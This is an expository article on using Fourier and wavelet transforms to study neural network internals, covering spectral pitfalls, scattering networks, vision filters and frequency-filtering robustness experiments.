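# Fourier and wavelet analysis as tools for understanding neural network internals

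## The transforms, and the axes along which they are applied

Fourier analysis rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Wavelet analysis rewrites it as a sum of short patterns, each with its own position and width. Engineers use both to analyse sound, images and weather records. Researchers who study artificial neural networks apply them to the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained network, none of them written by hand, to find out what the network computes. Sometimes a block of those numbers can be written as a sum of just a few waves. It is harder to tell whether the waves explain anything about the network's behaviour, and the answer depends partly on which numbers the researchers chose to transform and how they ordered them.

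A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number the layer outputs is the activation of one of its units, or neurons, for the given input. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a learned vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and its layers update that vector. At the end, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible output, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

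### The discrete Fourier transform

Take $N$ numbers in a fixed order, $x[0]$ to $x[N-1]$. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) replaces them with $N$ new numbers, which IEEE's *Discrete Fourier Transform* defines as

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1.$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine together, so $X[k]$ measures how closely the sequence follows a wave that completes $k$ cycles in $N$ steps. $X[k]$ is a complex number whose magnitude $|X[k]|$ gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave starts. The wave's period is $N/k$ steps. The spectrum is a plot of the amplitudes, or their squares, against $k$. For a sequence of real numbers, $X[N-k]$ has the same amplitude as $X[k]$, so the upper half of the spectrum mirrors the lower half and only the frequencies up to $N/2$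 carry separate information.

The transform runs backwards without loss: add up all the waves, divide by $N$, and the original numbers return. It also conserves total power, in the sense that

$$\sum_n |x[n]|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k |X[k]|^2.$$

A Fourier transform of a network's activations can be informative when a few frequencies hold most of the power. Being able to write the activations as waves shows nothing by itself, because every sequence has a Fourier transform, even random noise.

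The sequence (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) flips sign at every step and matches the wave at $k=4$ exactly, so their eight products add up to 8. At every other frequency, the products sum to zero. The spectrum is therefore a single spike at period 2, and its power, 8²/8 = 8, equals the sum of the sequence's eight squared values.

The DFT records a signal's position in its phases, which a plot of the amplitudes omits. Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, for numbers arranged on a circle, shifting a wave by $c$ steps only multiplies it by a constant of magnitude one, so the phases change and the amplitudes do not. For example, the pulse (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has amplitude 1 at every frequency, and so does the same pulse in any other position.

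A table with $M$ rows and $N$ columns has a two-dimensional DFT, with one frequency for each direction:

$$X[k,l] = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[m,n]\, e^{-2\pi i (km/M + ln/N)}.$$

Each component is now a set of parallel stripes, and $k$ and $l$ together determine their direction and spacing. The table can be an image or a small square filter in a vision network. It can also hold non-visual data, such as one neuron's activation for every pair of input numbers $a$ and $b$.

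### Wavelets

The simplest wavelet transform, the Haar transform, needs only averages and differences. Verma (2024), in *Wavelet GPT*, a proposal for building wavelets into language models, writes the two operations as the filters [½, ½] and [½, −½]. Take the numbers in pairs, record each pair's average and half its difference, then do the same to the averages until one number remains. For the step (4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8, 8):

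- the first round gives averages (4, 4, 8, 8) and differences (0, 0, 0, 0);
- the second round gives averages (4, 8) and differences (0, 0);
- the third round gives the average 6 and the difference −2.

The differences are the detail coefficients. Only one of the seven here is nonzero, and with the overall average it rebuilds the whole sequence as 6 − 2 on the left and 6 + 2 on the right. The DFT of the same step has amplitude 48 at frequency zero, which is the sum, about 10.5 at frequencies 1 and 7, and about 4.3 at frequencies 3 and 5. The remaining frequencies, all even, have amplitude zero. A wave with an even number of cycles repeats exactly in the second half, so the step's deviations from the average, −2 on the left and +2 on the right, cancel.

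Neither transform is better for every sequence, because each gives a short description only when its patterns fit the numbers. The alternating sequence produces one spike in the DFT but needs four Haar coefficients. The Haar result also depends on alignment. Shifting the step circularly by one place, to (8, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8), raises the number of nonzero detail coefficients from one to five and leaves the Fourier amplitudes unchanged.

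The continuous wavelet transform drops the fixed halves and quarters. It slides one pattern to any place $b$ and stretches it to any scale $a$. Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, use the Morlet wavelet, a cosine that fades out on both sides:

$$\psi(t) = e^{-t^2/2}\cos(5t), \qquad W(a,b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a}}\int s(t)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{t-b}{a}\right)dt.$$

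Here $s(t)$ is the signal, and a scalogram is a map of the squares of $W(a,b)$ by position and scale. The map holds far more numbers than the signal, and neighbouring entries come from overlapping stretches of the signal, so a broad bright patch is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why the axis needs an order

All of this takes the order of the numbers as given, and anyone free to choose the order can move the spike or remove it. Reordering the alternating sequence as (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) moves the spike from period 2 to period 4. Sorting it into (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) spreads the power over frequencies 1, 3, 5 and 7. The eight numbers and their total power stay the same in each case.

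The order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary in this way. If two neurons are swapped, along with the matching rows of the weight matrix before them and the matching columns of the one after, the network computes the same function. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) writes the general rule as $\widetilde W_\ell = P_\ell W_\ell P_{\ell-1}^{\top}$, where each $P$ is a reordering. The hidden dimensions of language models can be reordered in the same way. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) treats such reordering as an attack on methods that identify a model by its parameters, since it disguises the weights without retraining. A DFT taken over neuron index is therefore not meaningful by itself, because an equivalent network can have a different spectrum. If a researcher first sorts the neurons by some measured property,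 the transform is in effect taken along that property, and the result is only as good as the reason for choosing it.

Several axes in a network do have an order that comes from outside:

- Pixels. Neighbouring pixels show neighbouring bits of a scene, so a wave across an image or a filter is a visible texture.
- Input value. Feed in the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, record one activation or one entry of the embedding each time, and the recordings form a sequence. For arithmetic on a clock face the order is a circle, which is the setting of Zhao's account; mathematicians have similar transforms for operations that do not behave like steps round a circle.
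- Token position. Verma treats each coordinate of the vectors between a language model's layers as a signal that runs along the text.
- Layer. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025) follows each hidden dimension from the bottom of a language model to the top.
- Training step. A weight recorded once per step gives a sequence in time. This is easy to confuse with what Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, do: they transform the network's output along an input axis, repeat this as training goes on, and plot how the error at each frequency shrinks.

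The axis that is not transformed can be numbered arbitrarily. Suppose the rows of an embedding matrix represent the numbers 0 to 99 and the columns represent hidden dimensions. A DFT down each column is meaningful, and reordering the columns only changes the column number of each spectrum.

Even when the samples have a real order, the way they are taken can add a periodic pattern. *LLM Hallucination Detection* samples four different points inside every layer and concatenates them into one signal, with four samples per layer. If the four kinds of sample differ by a constant amount, that difference repeats every four samples and adds power at period 4 (and possibly period 2), whatever the model's input.

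### Leakage, aliasing, edges and short sequences

A DFT of length $N$ has only the frequencies 0, 1/$N$, 2/$N$ and so on. A wave whose frequency falls between two of these spreads over the neighbouring ones, an effect called spectral leakage. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, described a customer whose spectrum for a pure tone changed visibly after a slight change in the number of samples, for this reason alone. For example, a wave of period 10 completes ten cycles over the numbers 0 to 99 and gives a single spike. Over 0 to 127 it completes 12.8 cycles, so the tallest spike is at 13 cycles, with about 94% of its full height, and smaller spikes appear at 12 (23%), 14 (16%) and 11 (10%). Estimating the period from the tallest spike would then give 9.85 instead of 10. Tapering the sequence towards zero at both ends before the transform reduces the distant leakage but widens the peak.

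Sampling too sparsely causes aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slower one. The shortest period a sequence can represent is two steps, and any wave with a shorter period is aliased. For example, at eight evenly spaced points, a wave of nine cycles has exactly the same values as a wave of one cycle. Researchers who feed a network only even numbers can't detect whether it distinguishes odd from even, and if they feed it every ninth number, a pattern of period 10 will look like one of period 90.

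The edges of a sequence can distort its spectrum. All the waves in a DFT repeat after $N$ steps, so the transform in effect joins the end of the sequence to its beginning. The ramp (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7) does not oscillate, but its spectrum has amplitudes of about 10.5, 5.7, 4.3 and 4.0 at frequencies 1 to 4 because of the drop from 7 back to 0. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) sets aside all frequencies except the peaks for this reason. The problem does not arise on a clock face, where the last position really is next to the first, and this is one reason clock arithmetic suits Fourier analysis.

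Wavelets also have problems at the edges of a signal, where a wide wavelet extends past the data. Researchers call the affected part of a scalogram the cone of influence. MathWorks' *Boundary Effects and the Cone of Influence* says that no mathematically precise rule determines its extent. One convention puts the boundary where the transform has decayed to 2% of its peak. *A Practical Guide to Wavelet Analysis* (Torrence and Compo, 1998), a standard reference from meteorology, uses the wavelet's decay time instead.

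These limits matter most for short sequences, and the layer axis is very short. The models that Chakrabarti and colleagues examine have 12 to 36 layers. The smallest, GPT-2 Small, gives 13 samples per signal (the embedding and 12 layers), which their method turns into 169 coefficients, at 13 scales and 13 positions. A Morlet wavelet of scale 5 fades to about a third of its height about seven layers from its centre, but the middle of the network is only six layers from either end. So at scale 5 and above, every coefficient depends partly on the constant values they use to pad the signal. At scale 1, the wavelet's period is about 1.3 layers, shorter than the two-layer minimum, and the coefficient depends largely on the straight lines they draw between layers. These problems don't invalidate a comparison between two kinds of sentence, since both go through the same procedure, but they make "frequency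 across layers" a much looser notion than frequency in a long recording.

Short sequences also produce spikes by chance. In white noise of length 100, the strongest of the 49 frequencies between zero and the Nyquist frequency has on average about four and a half times the mean power. A spike should therefore be tested against noise before it counts as a finding. Torrence and Compo give significance tests of this kind for wavelets.

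### Two kinds of frequency, and two kinds of spectrum

The word "frequency" has two meanings in this literature. Xu and colleagues define image frequency as the rate at which brightness changes across neighbouring pixels, so a sharp edge has high image frequencies. They define response frequency as the rate at which the network's output changes as its input changes. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) sorts earlier studies by this distinction, which matters because a function can respond only to high image frequencies and still have a low response frequency, or the reverse. For example, a function that adds up an image's pixels with plus and minus signs in a checkerboard pattern responds only to the finest possible texture, which is the highest image frequency. Its output rises linearly as that texture gets stronger, so its response frequency is very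 low. The sine of a thousand times the image's average brightness has a high response frequency, because it oscillates rapidly as the average changes, but it ignores all detail in the image.

Response frequency is also much harder to measure. An image of 784 pixels has a separate frequency for each pixel, and even two values apiece would give 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations. Xu and colleagues therefore pick one direction $p$ in the space of images and compute

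$$\hat y_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, e^{-2\pi i k\,(p\cdot x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ the output for it, and $p\cdot x_i$ the image's position along the chosen direction (the $i$ next to $2\pi$ is still the imaginary unit). A function that looks smooth along $p$ can be jagged along some other direction. They say themselves that one direction is not enough, and add a coarser test that compares each output with an average over similar images.

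For $p$ they take the direction along which the images differ most. This direction can be found with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of vectors, one after another, each at right angles to those before. *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions* (2018) gives the method, which is to compute a matrix that summarises how the pixels vary together and take its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. PCA is also commonly used to plot a network's embeddings in two dimensions, but PCA itself can produce sinusoids when the data vary smoothly.

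"Spectrum" also has a second meaning, which doesn't involve waves or periods. Mathematicians use the word for the list of a matrix's eigenvalues, and machine-learning papers often use it for the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Papers on "spectral" properties of language models may use the word in this sense. For example, *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) reports, among other measures, the Fiedler value, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records the connections in a graph. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change a weight matrix's singular values, but it can change a DFT taken across the neurons. The two meanings are connected in the special case of a square matrix where each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping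 round to the front, because the eigenvectors of such a matrix are the Fourier waves.

### Probes and ablations

A transform describes numbers, but showing what a network does with them requires other tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal vectors. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026), for instance, fits $P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(Wh+b)$ separately at every layer, where $h$ is the layer's vector, $y$ is a label for the kind of response, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

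Ablation addresses that gap by removing a component, running the rest of the network and measuring what changes. The DFT is reversible, so the component can be a single frequency. A researcher transforms the activations along a meaningful axis, sets one frequency to zero, transforms back and runs the rest of the network. If performance collapses, the network needed that frequency on the inputs tested. Zhao cautions that in any ablation, another component might compensate on different inputs, and that the edited activations may be ones the network never produces in normal use, which can itself cause part of the damage.

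## 1996 to 2025: wavelet-like filters in vision networks

The pixels of an image have an undisputed order, and wavelet-like patterns appeared in models of vision long before deep learning, beginning with work on the brain. Simple cells, which are neurons in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex, each respond to a small part of the view, to edges at a particular angle, and to a limited band of image frequencies. They are therefore described as localised, oriented and band-pass, and two-dimensional wavelets share these properties. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether a learning rule could produce such filters from photographs alone.

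They modelled a small image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$ and minimised

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the patch, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. With $S(x)=\log(1+x^2)$, for example, splitting the same power between two coefficients gives a larger penalty than putting it all on one. The algorithm, called sparse coding, finds the best coefficients for each patch and then adjusts the patterns to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 presentations of 16×16-pixel patches, cut from ten photographs of the American northwest, the great majority of the 192 patterns had become short oriented stripes. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells.

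The wavelet shape depends on the structure of photographs as well as on sparsity. Olshausen and Field trained the same algorithm on artificial images made of isolated bright pixels, and it recovered the individual pixels. They also trained it on images made of gratings, which are Fourier waves that appear as stripes across the whole patch, and it recovered the gratings.

In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) point out that a sharp edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place. Correlations between pairs of pixels determine only the power spectrum, so they contain no information about this alignment. PCA uses only those correlations. On photographs it returns patterns that spread over the whole patch, and it returns identical-looking patterns for images with the amplitude spectrum of a photograph but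 random phases. A perfectly straight edge would align the phases at all frequencies, but natural contours bend, so their phases align only across nearby frequencies. Filters with a bandwidth of one or two octaves capture this alignment best.

A convolutional network slides small learned filters over an image and records each filter's response at every position, producing one map, or channel, per filter. The network is trained to label images correctly, usually without any term that encourages a sparse code, but its first layer still reliably contains Gabor filters, which are waves under a bell-shaped window, and detectors of colour contrast. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a catalogue of the neurons in a Google image classifier, describes this as common knowledge. The filters probably appear because training for correct labels and training for sparse codes both pick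 up the same image statistics. However, the shape of the first filters doesn't show what the network does with their output.

### The scattering transform

*Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) studies a network whose filters are all fixed in advance instead of learned, which made it possible to prove theorems about the network. A classifier needs a description of an image that stays the same when an object moves and changes only a little when the object bends. Fourier amplitudes stay the same when the object moves, but they can change a lot when it bends. Stretching an image by a fraction $s$ changes a wave's frequency from $\xi$ to $(1-s)\xi$, so higher frequencies shift more. A 1% stretch shifts a wave of 5 cycles per image by only 0.05 cycles per image, but it shifts a wave of 100 cycles per image by a whole cycle, to the next frequency in the DFT. Fine wavelets tolerate these shifts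 because each covers a wide band of frequencies.

The scattering transform has four steps:

1. **Wavelet convolution.** Slide a wavelet $\psi_\lambda$ over the image $x$, for each combination $\lambda$ of scale and direction. Each wavelet is a pair, one cosine-like and one sine-like, and gives two responses $c$ and $s$ at every position. Averaging these responses over the image would be useless, because a wavelet's positive and negative parts cancel and the average is always zero.
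2. **Modulus.** Replace the pair by $\sqrt{c^2+s^2}$. This keeps the strength of the response and discards its phase, which records where under the wavelet the edge lies.
3. **Averaging.** Blur the result with a window $\phi_J$ about $2^J$ pixels wide. A shift much smaller than the window now makes almost no difference.
4. **Repetition.** The blur has removed the detail in each map of moduli, so go back to the unblurred maps from step 2 and apply the wavelets, the modulus and the blur to them.

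Two rounds give the coefficients

$$S[\lambda_1,\lambda_2]\,x = \big|\,|x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|\star\phi_J,$$

where $\star$ stands for the sliding operation. Suppose an image contains waves of 20 and 23 cycles, both within the band of one wavelet. Their modulus rises and falls three times across the image, as two nearly equal musical notes beat against each other. The first average records only the overall strength, and the second round picks up the beat. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, show two different textures with the same power spectrum that first-round coefficients cannot tell apart and second-round coefficients separate easily.

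For a deformation that moves each point $u$ by $\tau(u)$, Mallat proved a bound on how much the description can change. With $m$ rounds, a constant $C$ and a smooth deformation, it is approximately

$$\|S(x_\tau)-S(x)\| \le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\max|\tau| + \max|\nabla\tau|\right).$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the deformed image. The first term in the brackets is the size of the displacement divided by the width of the window, and it gives near-invariance to translation. The second measures how much the displacement varies across the image, so it is zero for a pure shift and small for a slight bend. The bound does not depend on the frequency of the image's content, which is the improvement over Fourier amplitudes. For suitable wavelets the transform also conserves total power. Bruna and Mallat measured how that power is distributed for ordinary photographs. With the widest window, the first round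 held 73%, the second 22% and the third under 4%, so few rounds are needed.

A trained convolutional network similarly alternates convolutions, nonlinear functions and averaging, so the theorem explains how such a network *can* be stable. It doesn't imply that training leads to wavelets and moduli.

### Classification with fixed wavelets, and what learning added

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Bruna and Mallat's fixed wavelets did better than a convolutional network when training images were scarce. With 300 images, the wavelets had an error rate of 4.7%, against 7.2% for the network. With 10,000 images, the error rates were about the same. With all 60,000, the wavelets were again slightly better, at 0.43% against 0.53%, though with a different classifier applied to their outputs. On photographs of 61 materials, the error rate was 1% with the Fourier power spectrum, 0.5%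 with one round of scattering and 0.2% with two.

Digits and textures suit wavelets because images of the same class differ mostly by shifts, small deformations and changes of lighting. Bruna and Mallat said that photographs of objects vary in more complicated ways, and suggested keeping wavelets for the first two layers and learning the rest.

In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues tried a version of this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They followed the scattering transform with a single learned dictionary, used for sparse coding much as Olshausen and Field had used theirs, and then a classifier. This beat AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012 but was by then long out of date. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020), Zarka, Guth and Mallat matched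 the accuracy of ResNet-18, a stronger network, by adding learned 1×1 convolutions, which mix the channels at each position without using neighbouring pixels. Every filter that compared pixels was still a fixed wavelet, and the network learned only how to combine the wavelets' outputs.

It was still unclear which nonlinear operation mattered in these networks. The candidates were thresholding, which shrinks every coefficient and sets the small ones to zero but preserves phase, and the modulus, which discards phase and preserves amplitude. In *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021) argue that what mattered was the loss of phase, which they call "phase collapse". They report that an eleven-layer network using phase collapse matched ResNet-18 on ImageNet, although it learned only the matrices that mix channels. Networks that thresholded the amplitudes and kept the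 phases were significantly less accurate.

Ordinary networks do not compute a modulus, but they can come close. With ReLU, the usual name for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)=|c|+|s|,$$

which always lies between 1 and 1.42 times $\sqrt{c^2+s^2}$. Four filters of the same orientation and different phase, followed by a sum, are therefore nearly enough for phase collapse.

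In his summary of the work, Guth (2022) goes further and calls phase collapse the mechanism at play in deep networks. Equal accuracy is weak evidence for this claim, because two networks can classify equally well in different ways. More direct evidence would come from finding such groups of filters in a trained ResNet and measuring how restoring their phases affects its accuracy.

### High-low frequency detectors

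Some learned features are harder to derive from wavelets. Fifteen neurons about a third of the way through InceptionV1 respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred content on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as a feature that nobody on the research team would have predicted.

The team started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to excite each neuron as much as possible. They also found the photographs that excited it most, such as one of a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. Then they made artificial images in which two frequencies meet at a line, and varied the angle of the line and the ratio of the frequencies. Each neuron responds most strongly to a narrow range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons cover the full circle.

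The weights show how the network builds these detectors. All of them get their strongest inputs from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to high image frequencies and one that responds to low ones, both largely regardless of direction. Each detector has positive weights from the high-frequency group on one side of its field and negative weights on the other, with the signs reversed for the low-frequency group. In the next layer, eight of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to the detectors help to find boundaries, which often show up as a change from sharp to blurred. The team inferred this use from the weights, which is less direct than removing the detectors and measuring the effect. They found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all 29% to 33% of the way through the network.

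No single wavelet does this, because a wavelet responds to one frequency band, whereas the detectors respond where the dominant band changes. Two rounds of scattering come closer. The modulus of a fine wavelet's response is large over feathers and small over blur, so a coarse wavelet applied to that map will respond at the boundary. But scattering does not pool fine texture over all directions or subtract low frequencies from high ones. A learned mixture of channels could do both, but nothing in the wavelet dictionary distinguishes that mixture from the many other possible ones.

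### Oscillating patterns in image denoisers

One can also look for waves in the function that a whole network computes. A denoiser takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one, and a diffusion model generates pictures by applying a denoiser repeatedly, starting from pure noise. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional denoisers on sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 photographs of faces. Networks trained on up to 100 photographs memorised them and generated near-copies. Those trained on 1,000 generated distorted versions of training faces. Those trained on 100,000 removed noise equally well from new faces and training faces.

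The team then trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of photographs and gave both networks the same starting noise. With 100,000 photographs each, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which resembled nothing in either training set. A hundred thousand examples are very few for images of 6,400 pixels, so something about these networks must make them favour a good solution.

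To find out what, Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed the denoiser's Jacobian. This is a matrix whose entries give the change in each output pixel for a slight change in each input pixel. Their networks contain no additive constants, so the Jacobian at a noisy image $y$ reproduces the network's output exactly. If it is also symmetric, which is approximately true, the output is

$$f(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\langle y,e_k(y)\rangle\,e_k(y).$$

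Each eigenvector $e_k$ is itself an image, and $\langle y,e_k\rangle$ measures how much of it $y$ contains. The network preserves that component when the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is near 1 and removes it as noise when $\lambda_k$ is near 0. For faces, the eigenvectors oscillate along the contours and across the smooth regions, and the oscillations get faster as $\lambda_k$ falls. These patterns are different for every image, unlike Fourier waves or wavelets, and the paper calls them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

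The waves could have come from the architecture, but not from a Fourier transform, since none was involved. Kadkhodaie and colleagues note that the eigenvectors of a convolution are sinusoids, and they presume that the adaptation to contours comes from the ReLUs.

Their most telling experiment used images of a single disk, for which waves are the wrong choice. These images can vary in only five ways (horizontal position, vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disk and of the background), so at low noise an ideal denoiser keeps five components and removes the rest. The trained network kept those five but also several oscillating ones, which hurt its performance. On artificial images of smooth regions with smooth outlines, for which contour-following waves are theoretically close to the best choice, the networks improved at the theoretically best rate as the noise fell. When the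 team scrambled the pixels of all the face images in the same way, which separates neighbouring pixels but destroys no information, the networks did much worse.

This is good evidence that convolutional denoisers favour such patterns, though the paper does not formally define them. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further support for harmonic patterns in convolutional denoisers, but reports that the diffusion transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens, does not appear to induce such patterns.

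### Early layers or whole networks

A modest reading of this evidence is that wavelets describe the first layer or two well, where networks pick up the statistics of edges, but later layers need other concepts. A more ambitious reading is that wavelets explain how convolutional networks handle space at every depth. Phase collapse and a result on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional architecture, support the ambitious reading. Much like the learned scattering networks, ConvNeXt splits convolution into two steps, with one set of filters comparing pixels within a single channel and a 1×1 step mixing the channels.

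The pixel-comparing filters of trained networks of this type cluster into eight typical shapes, called the "master key filters". In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) modelled the eight as differences between neighbouring values of an image blurred by a bell-shaped window. Such filters are closely related to wavelets because their positive and negative weights cancel. A reduced ConvNeXt limited to eight idealised filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its filters from scratch.

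The ambitious reading is therefore plausible for the part of a convolutional network that compares pixels, but it does not cover the part that mixes channels. The same eight filters could serve a network that classifies dog breeds and one that classifies trucks, and the two would differ in how they mix channels. In the eleven-layer network of Guth and colleagues, training changes only the mixing matrices. Channels, like neurons, have no natural order for a Fourier or wavelet transform to use.

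## 2017 to 2026: the image frequencies and scales that classifiers use

The shape of a filter shows which patterns activate it, but not whether the trained classifier depends on those patterns. Researchers test this by altering one band of image frequencies and measuring the change in accuracy. They take the two-dimensional DFT of each image, set some coefficients to zero or add noise to them, transform back and run the network on the result. Low-pass filtering keeps only the coefficients near zero frequency and blurs the image, while high-pass filtering keeps only the others and leaves faint outlines and fine texture.

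### Filtering the images

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked whether convolutional networks learn what objects look like or only statistics that the training and test images happen to share. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which consists of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They made a low-pass version of it, and another version with a random mask, drawn once and applied to every image, that removed each frequency with a probability of 10%. They judged from sample images that people could still recognise the objects easily, but they did not test this on human subjects. Then they trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them, with these error rates:

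| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-pass test | Random-mask test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random mask | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A slight blur more than quadrupled the error rate of the network trained on ordinary photographs. A 92-layer network had similar gaps, so depth made little difference. Jo and Bengio concluded that such networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. They doubted that training on all three versions fixed this, and thought the network had more likely learned a superficial tolerance of those particular filters.

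The second row suggests that most of the added errors in the first row arose because the network had not been trained on blurred images. A network that had been trained on them misclassified only 7.1%, so the information lost to blurring can explain about two of the 18 points by which the error rate rose.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the part of an image that a low-pass filter removes. For some CIFAR-10 images, a network classified the barely visible high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original. The network can't be both accurate and robust on such an image, because if it classifies the original correctly, removing detail that people hardly notice makes it fail.

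Eight hand-picked images show that this can happen, but not how often. The team also trained networks on images filtered to keep only some frequencies, then tested them on the ordinary images. Networks trained on about the lowest 5% of the frequencies reached 62% accuracy. Training on all the remaining frequencies gave 20%, and training on only the finer of these gave about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The team also found that a network trained on correct labels learns the low image frequencies first. This is separate from the order in which networks learn response frequencies.

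The 20% and 10% figures probably understate how useful the high frequencies are, because the low frequencies that dominate the test images were new to these networks. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, their network reached over 50% accuracy from high-frequency content so faint that they had to rescale it to display it, and over 30% from images that looked like blobs of colour.

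Researchers face a trade-off whichever filter they use. If they filter only the test images, they study the original network on inputs unlike any in its training. If they retrain on filtered images, the inputs are familiar but the network is a different one, so the result measures how much information the frequency band contains, not how much of it the original network used.

### Fourier heat maps

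A gentler experiment leaves the image intact and adds a single wave to it. Yin and colleagues do this for every frequency in turn:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and construct the striped pattern $U_{i,j}$ whose DFT is zero everywhere except at that frequency and its mirror image. Scale the pattern so that its squared values add up to one.
2. Add it to each test image $X$, giving $X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$, where $v$ is the strength and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random.
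3. Measure the network's error rate on the altered images, and colour the cell $(i,j)$ of a chart accordingly.

The chart, with the lowest frequencies in the middle, is the network's Fourier heat map. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used a strength of 15.7, which typically changes each pixel by about 7% of the brightness range. An ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on images with added Gaussian noise made it much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it, had the same effect.

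This trade-off explains why training on noisy images helps with some corruptions and hurts with others, which had puzzled earlier researchers. Random noise has more of its power at high frequencies than photographs do, whereas fog and loss of contrast mostly change the low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under one common kind of noise from 68% to 92%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% at reduced contrast. AutoAugment, which uses a more varied set of alterations, avoided most of the trade-off and raised average accuracy across all the corruptions from 77% to 86%.

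The explanation fails in one case. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The heat map improved at low frequencies, as expected, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because photographs have most of their power there. Another possible reason is that the noise matches only the strengths of the waves in fog, not how those waves line up with each other or with the picture underneath.

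A single frequency band can contain many different features. Fur, printed letters and the edge of a table all have power at high frequencies, and a cell in the heat map gives one error rate for all of them. A network that fails when someone adds fine stripes to an image may have lost any of these features, or it may be responding to the stripes as if they were a texture.

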